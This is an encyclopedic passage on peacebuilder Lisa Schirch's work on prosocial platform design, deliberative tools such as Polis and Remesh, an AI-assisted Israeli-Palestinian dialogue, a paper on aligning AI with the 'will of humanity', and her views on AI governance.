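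The Amish model is hard to scale up from a congregation of a few dozen families who share a faith to a platform whose users may number in the billions and agree on very little. Community review can also conflict with the agency that Schirch puts first, since an Amish member who wants a television must go without it or leave. In the essay, she raises her colleague Paul Heidebrecht's question about who has the power to judge what is good for society, but she doesn't answer it.

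### From diagnosis to design

Schirch told the University of Notre Dame that she came to feel researchers were "just studying the negative side of technology". She had already begun to look at the positive side in *25 Spheres of Digital Peacebuilding and PeaceTech* (2020), which lists 25 areas where technology can serve peacebuilding goals. She observed that people in Silicon Valley rarely mentioned peacebuilding and that most peacebuilders didn't know how much technology could do for them.

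She then interviewed nearly 60 people from technology companies and civil society for *A Roadmap for Collaboration on Technology and Social Cohesion* (2023). Social cohesion is trust and cooperation among a society's groups, and between those groups and their institutions. Peacebuilders know how to build it locally but can't reach as many people as platforms do, so Schirch suggested that engineers spend time with peacebuilding organisations and peacebuilders work inside technology companies. The companies would need some persuading. In *The case for prosocial tech design governance* (2025), she recalls that most of the staff she studied at major companies blamed users for harmful content and called their platforms "neutral mirrors".

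Colin Rule, who designed eBay's system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, argued that doing so was good for business. His data showed that customers who felt unfairly treated in a dispute left, while those whose disputes the company resolved became more loyal than customers who had never had one. He told investors that spending $10 million would save them $150 million. This argument is stronger for an online shop than for a platform that makes money from quarrels, which has less reason to settle them.

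The roadmap was for the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, a network that Schirch co-founded and co-chairs. The council launched in February 2023 with a conference in San Francisco. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance* puts attendance at over 200, half from the technology community and half from peacebuilding and similar work, while the blueprint puts it at 350. Speakers repeatedly called for more work on design and less on content moderation, which removes harmful posts after people have written them. Schirch made a similar case in *The Promise of Designing Tech for Social Cohesion*, an essay she wrote with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Shamil Idriss of the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground.

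### The 2025 blueprint

Schirch published the blueprint in May 2025 through the Council, Notre Dame and the Toda Peace Institute. Prosocial design means designing a platform's features and algorithms to put trust, cooperation and problem solving before time spent on the platform. She proposes that an independent non-profit body audit platforms and certify them in five tiers, similar to the way the LEED scheme certifies green buildings. A platform could earn some tiers without the others.

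| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum standards | Basic safety, privacy and user control | Users can turn off autoplay and endless scrolling |
| 2. Low-barrier features | Small prompts and obstacles that discourage bad behaviour | A warning before someone posts an abusive comment |
| 3. Ranking | Which posts people see first | Posts rise if people from opposing groups approve of them |
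| 4. Platforms for deliberation | The purpose and funding of the whole platform | Polis, a tool for large public discussions |
| 5. Middleware | Who arranges the feed | Users choose an outside company to filter their posts |

She wants governments to make the minimum standards compulsory, like a building code, so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. Her starting point is the Neely Design Code, a set of nine rules from the University of Southern California. It would limit what new, untrusted accounts can do and make companies publish the results of experiments on their users that bear on society. According to the blueprint, Tier 1 doesn't change the advertising business. But the code would also require platforms to rank posts by what users themselves consider good instead of by viewing time, comments and shares, which would be a very large change for Facebook.

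The second tier has better evidence than most of the others, though the effects are often modest. The company OpenWeb, for example, warned commenters when software flagged their drafts as offensive. About a third edited their drafts, and just over half of those edits were acceptable, so the warnings fixed fewer than one in five flagged comments.

The rest of the blueprint concerns research and markets. Independent auditors would examine algorithms and privacy protection as accountants examine a company's books. A legal "safe harbour" would stop companies from suing researchers who collect public data from platforms, as long as they protect users' privacy. Schirch also wants governments to enforce antitrust law, give small companies fair access to the large platforms' systems and, in some cases, break up those platforms. She warns that a break-up could leave several smaller companies with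 weaker moderation.

The most ambitious proposal is to make platforms pay for the social damage their designs cause, through legal liability, compulsory insurance or a "polarization tax". Such a tax requires a way to measure the damage, and the blueprint is weak on how to do this. One of its suggested measures of public trust is how often users write words such as "fair" or "corrupt". A platform where Afghans complained about their government's corruption, which Schirch saw as a cause of the war, would have been useful but might have scored badly on this measure.

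The University of Notre Dame reports that the blueprint draws on a dozen workshops with more than 450 experts. The blueprint lists twelve events, but these include a law school panel and meetings with congressional offices, and its methods section mentions only eight workshops. Still, Schirch showed drafts to investors, technologists and civil society groups from many countries, which is rare for such proposals.

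There is little sign so far that anyone has adopted the blueprint. After its release, Schirch told the University of Notre Dame that she spent her days on calls with people around the world who were trying to put it into practice, but the university's profile names no government or company that had adopted it. *Advancing ‘prosocial tech design’ and shaping the EU’s platform design governance* (Reviglio and Giovanardi, 2025) relates the ideas to European policy, but this brief came out of a workshop that Giovanardi, Schirch and others organised on the draft. Utah's Digital Choice Act, with a start date of July 2026, requires platforms to let users move their data and communicate across services, much as Tier 5 does. However, Utah passed it before the blueprint came out, and Schirch cites it as an existing example.

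### Who decides what is prosocial?

Certifying a platform as prosocial requires deciding what good behaviour looks like, so critics of content moderation may reasonably suspect that it is moderation under another name. Schirch replies that she wants to govern design, not content. Her reply works well for endless scrolling, autoplay and privacy settings, because rules about these treat posts alike whatever their politics.

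It doesn't work for much of Tier 3, where toxicity filters require a judgement about which posts are hateful and credibility scores require one about which sources are accurate. The X experiment, some of the best evidence for changing the ranking, also relied on a language model to assess what people had written. Schirch concedes in the blueprint that "prosocial" may reflect the values of whoever is dominant, and that demoting harmful posts can become soft censorship, especially under authoritarian governments. She calls for open deliberation and pluralistic governance to prevent this but gives few details.

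Middleware is a better answer because it would let people choose among competing filters, though some would choose one that hid everything they disagreed with. Ranking posts by agreement across groups also avoids having a central judge decide what is hateful or true. But protest movements' demands often divide people at first, so this ranking could make their posts harder to find, and Schirch's guide with Nadine Bloch treats such movements as a step towards fair negotiation.

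## Deliberative technology and public control of AI

Schirch uses the term "deliberative technology" for public decision-making tools that let many people propose ideas, vote on one another's ideas and see where they agree and differ. Ranking by agreement across groups, one of many options in her blueprint, is central to these tools. She works with them in her PeaceTech and Polarization Lab at Notre Dame and has co-written papers on using them to decide how AI systems should behave.

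### How Polis and Remesh work

A Polis consultation starts with an open question. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024), which Schirch wrote with 26 others, gives the example of how a new minimum wage law will affect Seattle. The organisers write the first few statements. Participants see statements in random order and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, for later participants to vote on. Nobody can reply to anyone else, which Schirch thinks keeps attention on the ideas and prevents personal attacks.

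The software then sorts people into opinion groups based on how they vote, so the groups needn't match political parties or ethnic groups. *Advancing Democracy as a Digital Public Service* (Schirch, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an issue such as migration or abortion may have five to ten opinion groups instead of two hostile camps.

Finding agreement across groups takes a different calculation from counting votes. Suppose 70 people fall into group A and 30 into group B:

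| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 5% | 68% | 5% |
| Statement 2 | 62% | 65% | about 63% | 62% |

A majority count ranks statement 1 first because group A has enough votes to carry it alone. A bridging algorithm, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree, ranks statement 2 first. The simplest such algorithm, max-min agreement, scores each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Group size doesn't affect the score, so the ranking would be the same if group B had three members. This protects minorities, but it also lets a very small group block something nearly everyone else wants.

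*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) also describes the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on X that attaches users' corrections to posts. The algorithm predicts each vote by adding four terms: how readily people agree in general, how readily this person agrees, how much general appeal the statement has, and whether the person and the statement are on the same side of the main division. The last term accounts for partisan support, so general appeal measures the support that remains. The algorithm then selects statements with high general appeal.

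Remesh works more like a very large focus group. Participants, often all online at once, answer open questions in their own words and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. Nobody has time to vote on every answer, so the software predicts the missing votes from the votes cast. It reports agreement for each demographic group the organisers chose in advance.

### What the consultations changed

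*Defending Democracy with Deliberative Technology* (Schirch, 2024) recommends these tools to policymakers, think tanks, technology companies and civil society as a way to slow the decline of democracy. Schirch argues the case more fully in a magazine essay, *Discourse Correction*, where she writes that democracy needs people who believe they can influence policy, some trust between social groups, and some trust in institutions. She estimates that about 1 per cent of users do the talking on most social media. Polls collect the views of more people, but only on questions that the pollsters wrote. Deliberative tools let participants shape the discussion.

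Schirch's best example is Taiwan, where taxi drivers objected when Uber tried to enter the market in 2015. Polis users came to agree that Uber should have no competitive advantage over taxis and that its cars should be registered, and she reports that the government based its regulations on those deliberations. The deliberations had a traceable effect on policy but did not end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the government raised its fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car rental companies.

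The evidence from Libya and Yemen is weaker. The United Nations used Remesh in both countries in 2020 to let citizens comment on peace efforts. Officials responded on live television, and according to Schirch the UN reported high engagement. Konya and colleagues add that the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used Remesh in Libya during ceasefire negotiations. Neither account identifies any part of an agreement that came from these dialogues. Libya's warring sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, but the national elections planned for December 2021 never took place.

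Schirch also mentions a small result, in which a British teenager who took part in a Polis discussion on climate change received funding for a rotating solar panel. Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that public participation tied to formal decisions increases people's engagement and satisfaction with democracy, but this evidence does not cover consultations without that tie.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

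The most detailed test that Schirch has worked on took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. She co-wrote the Konya and colleagues study with six others. The team ran it with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, and more than 100 peacebuilders took part.

The organisers first held three separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, and then a joint dialogue with about 120 people. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should take the risk of participating without reassuring results from the other groups.

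In each round, participants used Remesh to answer questions and vote. The team then used both max-min agreement and the Community Notes rule to pick out statements with support across groups. A language model condensed these into a short list, keeping participants' own words where possible. Native speakers and representatives of each side checked the result. Finally, participants voted on the list, with no AI involved in the count.

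The separate dialogues asked people for their "red lines", meaning things they would not do themselves or would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Israeli participants also objected to any justification of the 7 October attack, and the facilitators worried that this would rule out discussing why it had happened. They decided that people could explain the attack's causes without crossing a red line, as long as they did not call it morally right.

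The joint dialogue produced five demands for world leaders, each supported by at least 90% of every group. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region. In the group least favourable to each message, support ranged from 84% for ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements to 96% for both peoples' right to self-determination.

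These figures are high partly because the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and because the ranking had removed divisive statements before the final vote. The team calls its work a case study, not research, because it was done to support peace efforts and not for academic purposes. The team also had little chance to run controlled experiments, so it can't tell which parts of the process produced the agreement. For safety, it published only results that showed common ground or explained the method, and gave no separate figures for each side. The study therefore shows that these groups could agree on ten substantial statements in the middle of a war, but not how much they disagreed about or whether other Israelis and Palestinians would agree. The demands went into a joint letter for the Alliance's advocacy, but the study reports no change in any government's position.

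### Problems with the method

People who volunteer for a consultation differ from those who don't. Konya and colleagues suggest letting a varied group of volunteers discuss the issues online, then putting the final vote to a representative sample by telephone and in person, including people in refugee camps. This would be a good remedy, though it would lose some of the speed and low cost that make the tools attractive. Messaging apps can also widen access, though the people who take part are still volunteers. Lena Slachmuijlder, who co-chairs the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, describes in Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI* how the peacebuilding organisation Build Up reached thousands of Sudanese through automated WhatsApp conversations.

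Open consultations are also exposed to fake accounts and organised voting. Bridging gives some protection, because extra votes from one side don't help a statement that the other side rejects. However, Polis builds its groups from the votes, so a coordinated bloc could imitate its opponents, or form its own group and block statements it dislikes. Polis co-founder Colin Megill explained the platform's defences at a June 2024 workshop that Schirch helped run for peacebuilders from 19 countries. *Deliberative Technology* (Schirch, 2024), her report on the workshop, still lists security as an open research question. Checking identities would help, but it conflicts with the anonymity that lets people in a war zone speak honestly.

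AI summaries create a different risk. When the Israeli-Palestinian team tested versions of its software, native speakers who didn't know how each version worked preferred the ones with instructions and examples in their own language, so the choice of instructions affected how well the model represented people. Slachmuijlder cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes in Gaza that were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. That model is now very old, and answering questions differs from summarising, but such an error would matter a great deal in a dialogue about the war. The team's main safeguard was the final vote, which allows participants to reject a summary that misrepresents them. But they can't vote for an idea that the model left out, and only a person who compares the summary with the original statements is likely to notice the omission.

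Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging also tends to favour vague statements, since nearly everyone can agree to them. Their results only partly fit this pattern. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity won 93%, compared with 84% for the call to end the occupation, but the specific demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages won 92%. Asking people to rank the statements helps by separating what they care about from what they merely accept. The team would also like software that measures how concrete a statement is.

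The most serious problem is that officials can ignore the results. Goldberg and colleagues list several reasons why they do, including staff turnover, a change of government and a lack of political will. Kelly (2026), in *The First Amendment Promise of Deliberative Technology*, draws on more than 100 interviews with congressional staff and blames poor infrastructure more than a lack of will. If she is right, better tools would help in Congress, but not with officials who don't want to listen. Officials are more likely to act on a consultation that their own government runs. California's Office of Data and Innovation, for example, asked people in Los Angeles to deliberate online about recovery from the 2025 wildfires. Schirch and her co-authors praise the project but name no decision that came from it. Workshop participants were still asking when policymakers respond to this kind of public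 agreement and how to measure the effect.

### The "will of humanity"

AI alignment means making AI systems act on intended goals and values, which raises the question of whose. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues propose using the same kinds of tools to answer it. Schirch is one of the paper's eight named authors. They argue that humanity should be able to choose its own future, and that people should therefore choose the goals of the most powerful systems, including governments and companies as well as AI, because those goals will largely determine that future.

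They call the proposed target the "will of humanity". Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the considered preferences that determine what the person chooses to do. The will of humanity consists of everyone's preferences about possible futures, including those that conflict.

To make this usable, they imagine a very large table, the "Will matrix". Each row is a person, and each column is an item about the future, such as a policy, a value or a wish. Each cell records how well the item fits what that person wants. To judge a possible future for one person, they multiply each cell in that person's row by how far the future fulfils the item, then add up the results. People could never fill in the whole table. They calculate that if everybody on Earth contributed one item and then voted every ten seconds for a year, without sleeping, they would cover 0.04% of it. Software would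 have to predict most of the rest, and someone would have to decide which questions people spend their time on.

The authors also argue that a vote reveals someone's will only if voting for an item makes it more likely to happen and the voter knows this. This condition is relevant to consultations nobody acts on. They prove in an appendix that it can hold in a simple case, where an AI system adds up the votes and picks the option with the highest total. The proof is easy because a vote for an option raises its total, but persuading a company or a government to run its most powerful system this way would be much harder.

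The paper leaves open how to combine different people's preferences into one decision. Its proof uses a simple average, but only for convenience. In the example of groups A and B, an average would choose statement 1, while max-min agreement would choose statement 2. An AI system could therefore follow the "will of humanity" either by siding with the majority or by looking for a compromise. Choosing between these is an old political problem that collecting more votes doesn't solve.

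The paper ends with three "mandates for action":

- produce a record of the will of humanity that everyone accepts as legitimate and anyone can use;
- build deliberation supported by AI into powerful institutions;
- make sure that the most powerful AI systems are aligned with the will of humanity.

The authors estimate that this could raise the power humanity uses in line with its will from about 5 terawatts to 9. The estimate depends on guesses, such as the guess that a liberal democracy already uses 60% of its power as its people want, so it is weak evidence.

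One of the eight, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, added a signed statement of his reservations. He supported the general aim of tying powerful AI to collective decisions, but thought that "the will of humanity" could wrongly suggest that people share one coherent set of goals. He also thought that calling it a "signal" might lead someone to think a poll was enough. A poll is much cheaper than a deliberation, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to use one. Finally, he feared that talk of "winning the AI race" could be counterproductive.

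Schirch, Konya, Ovadya and the peace polling researcher Colin Irwin developed an earlier version of the Israeli-Palestinian method for an OpenAI programme on democratic input. Members of the public used it to develop policies on questions such as how AI assistants should give medical advice. OpenAI did not commit to adopting the results.

### What Schirch thinks of AI

Schirch has been gloomier about AI in her public comments than the alignment paper is. In May 2023 she told the University of Notre Dame that AI could help people make better decisions together, but that it also gave autocratic governments advanced tools for propaganda. Five days later, in a television interview listed in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *In the Press* (2023), she said regulation was needed "yesterday, if not five years ago". She complained that nobody in government had the job of understanding AI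 as a weapon. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that November.

In a news report that the Keough School of Global Affairs summarises, she also warned that AI could have catastrophic results for humanity. Her Notre Dame colleague Tim Weninger, a computer scientist, disagreed in the same report, saying he did not believe that AI would directly threaten humans in the near future. Their views are closer than they sound, because Schirch mainly fears an indirect threat, in which AI propaganda turns people against one another until they can't govern themselves.

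More recently, she told the University of Notre Dame that AI was worsening the harms she had described in her 2021 book on social media. She wants democratic governments to invest in AI and social media as public infrastructure that has to be safe. She would also like an independent body to give each system a simple grade, such as an A-plus or a D, so that the public can choose between them. A single grade could hide a lot, since a chatbot that protects privacy well might still be very good at writing propaganda. In the same interview, Schirch warns that these systems are "political machines" that can be hijacked. Public funding carries that risk too, because a government that turned authoritarian would inherit whatever its predecessor had built.

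In Peace Policy, a Kroc Institute publication, Schirch wrote that a world without AI "would probably be a better world". Since that choice isn't available, she wants peacebuilders to learn how AI works and help decide how to govern it.

She has done some of this through the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland that set up a panel on AI and peacebuilding. She is one of six editors of the panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding*, published in September 2025. Her IPIE profile calls her the panel's vice chair, but when the report was published, the IPIE gave that title to Evelyne Tauchnitz, and a Social Science Research Council event listing called Schirch a panel member.

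The panel reviewed more than 600 documents and found promising uses of AI in early warning of violence, public dialogue, crisis mapping and reducing hostility online. It also warned that the same technology can help governments watch and repress civilians. IPIE's *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025) lists the panel's recommendations, which include putting human rights first in design and supporting smaller language models that suit local conditions.

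Slachmuijlder's account of the report adds other obstacles: unreliable electricity and internet in conflict zones, tools designed mainly in English, ethical rules that nobody enforces, and pilot projects that end when donor funding runs out. She concludes that AI has already proved its value for peacebuilding and that the remaining problem is getting institutions to use it. The panel itself seems more cautious. One of its recommendations is that funders make data on failures as widely available as data on successes, and until they do, nobody can say how often these projects work.
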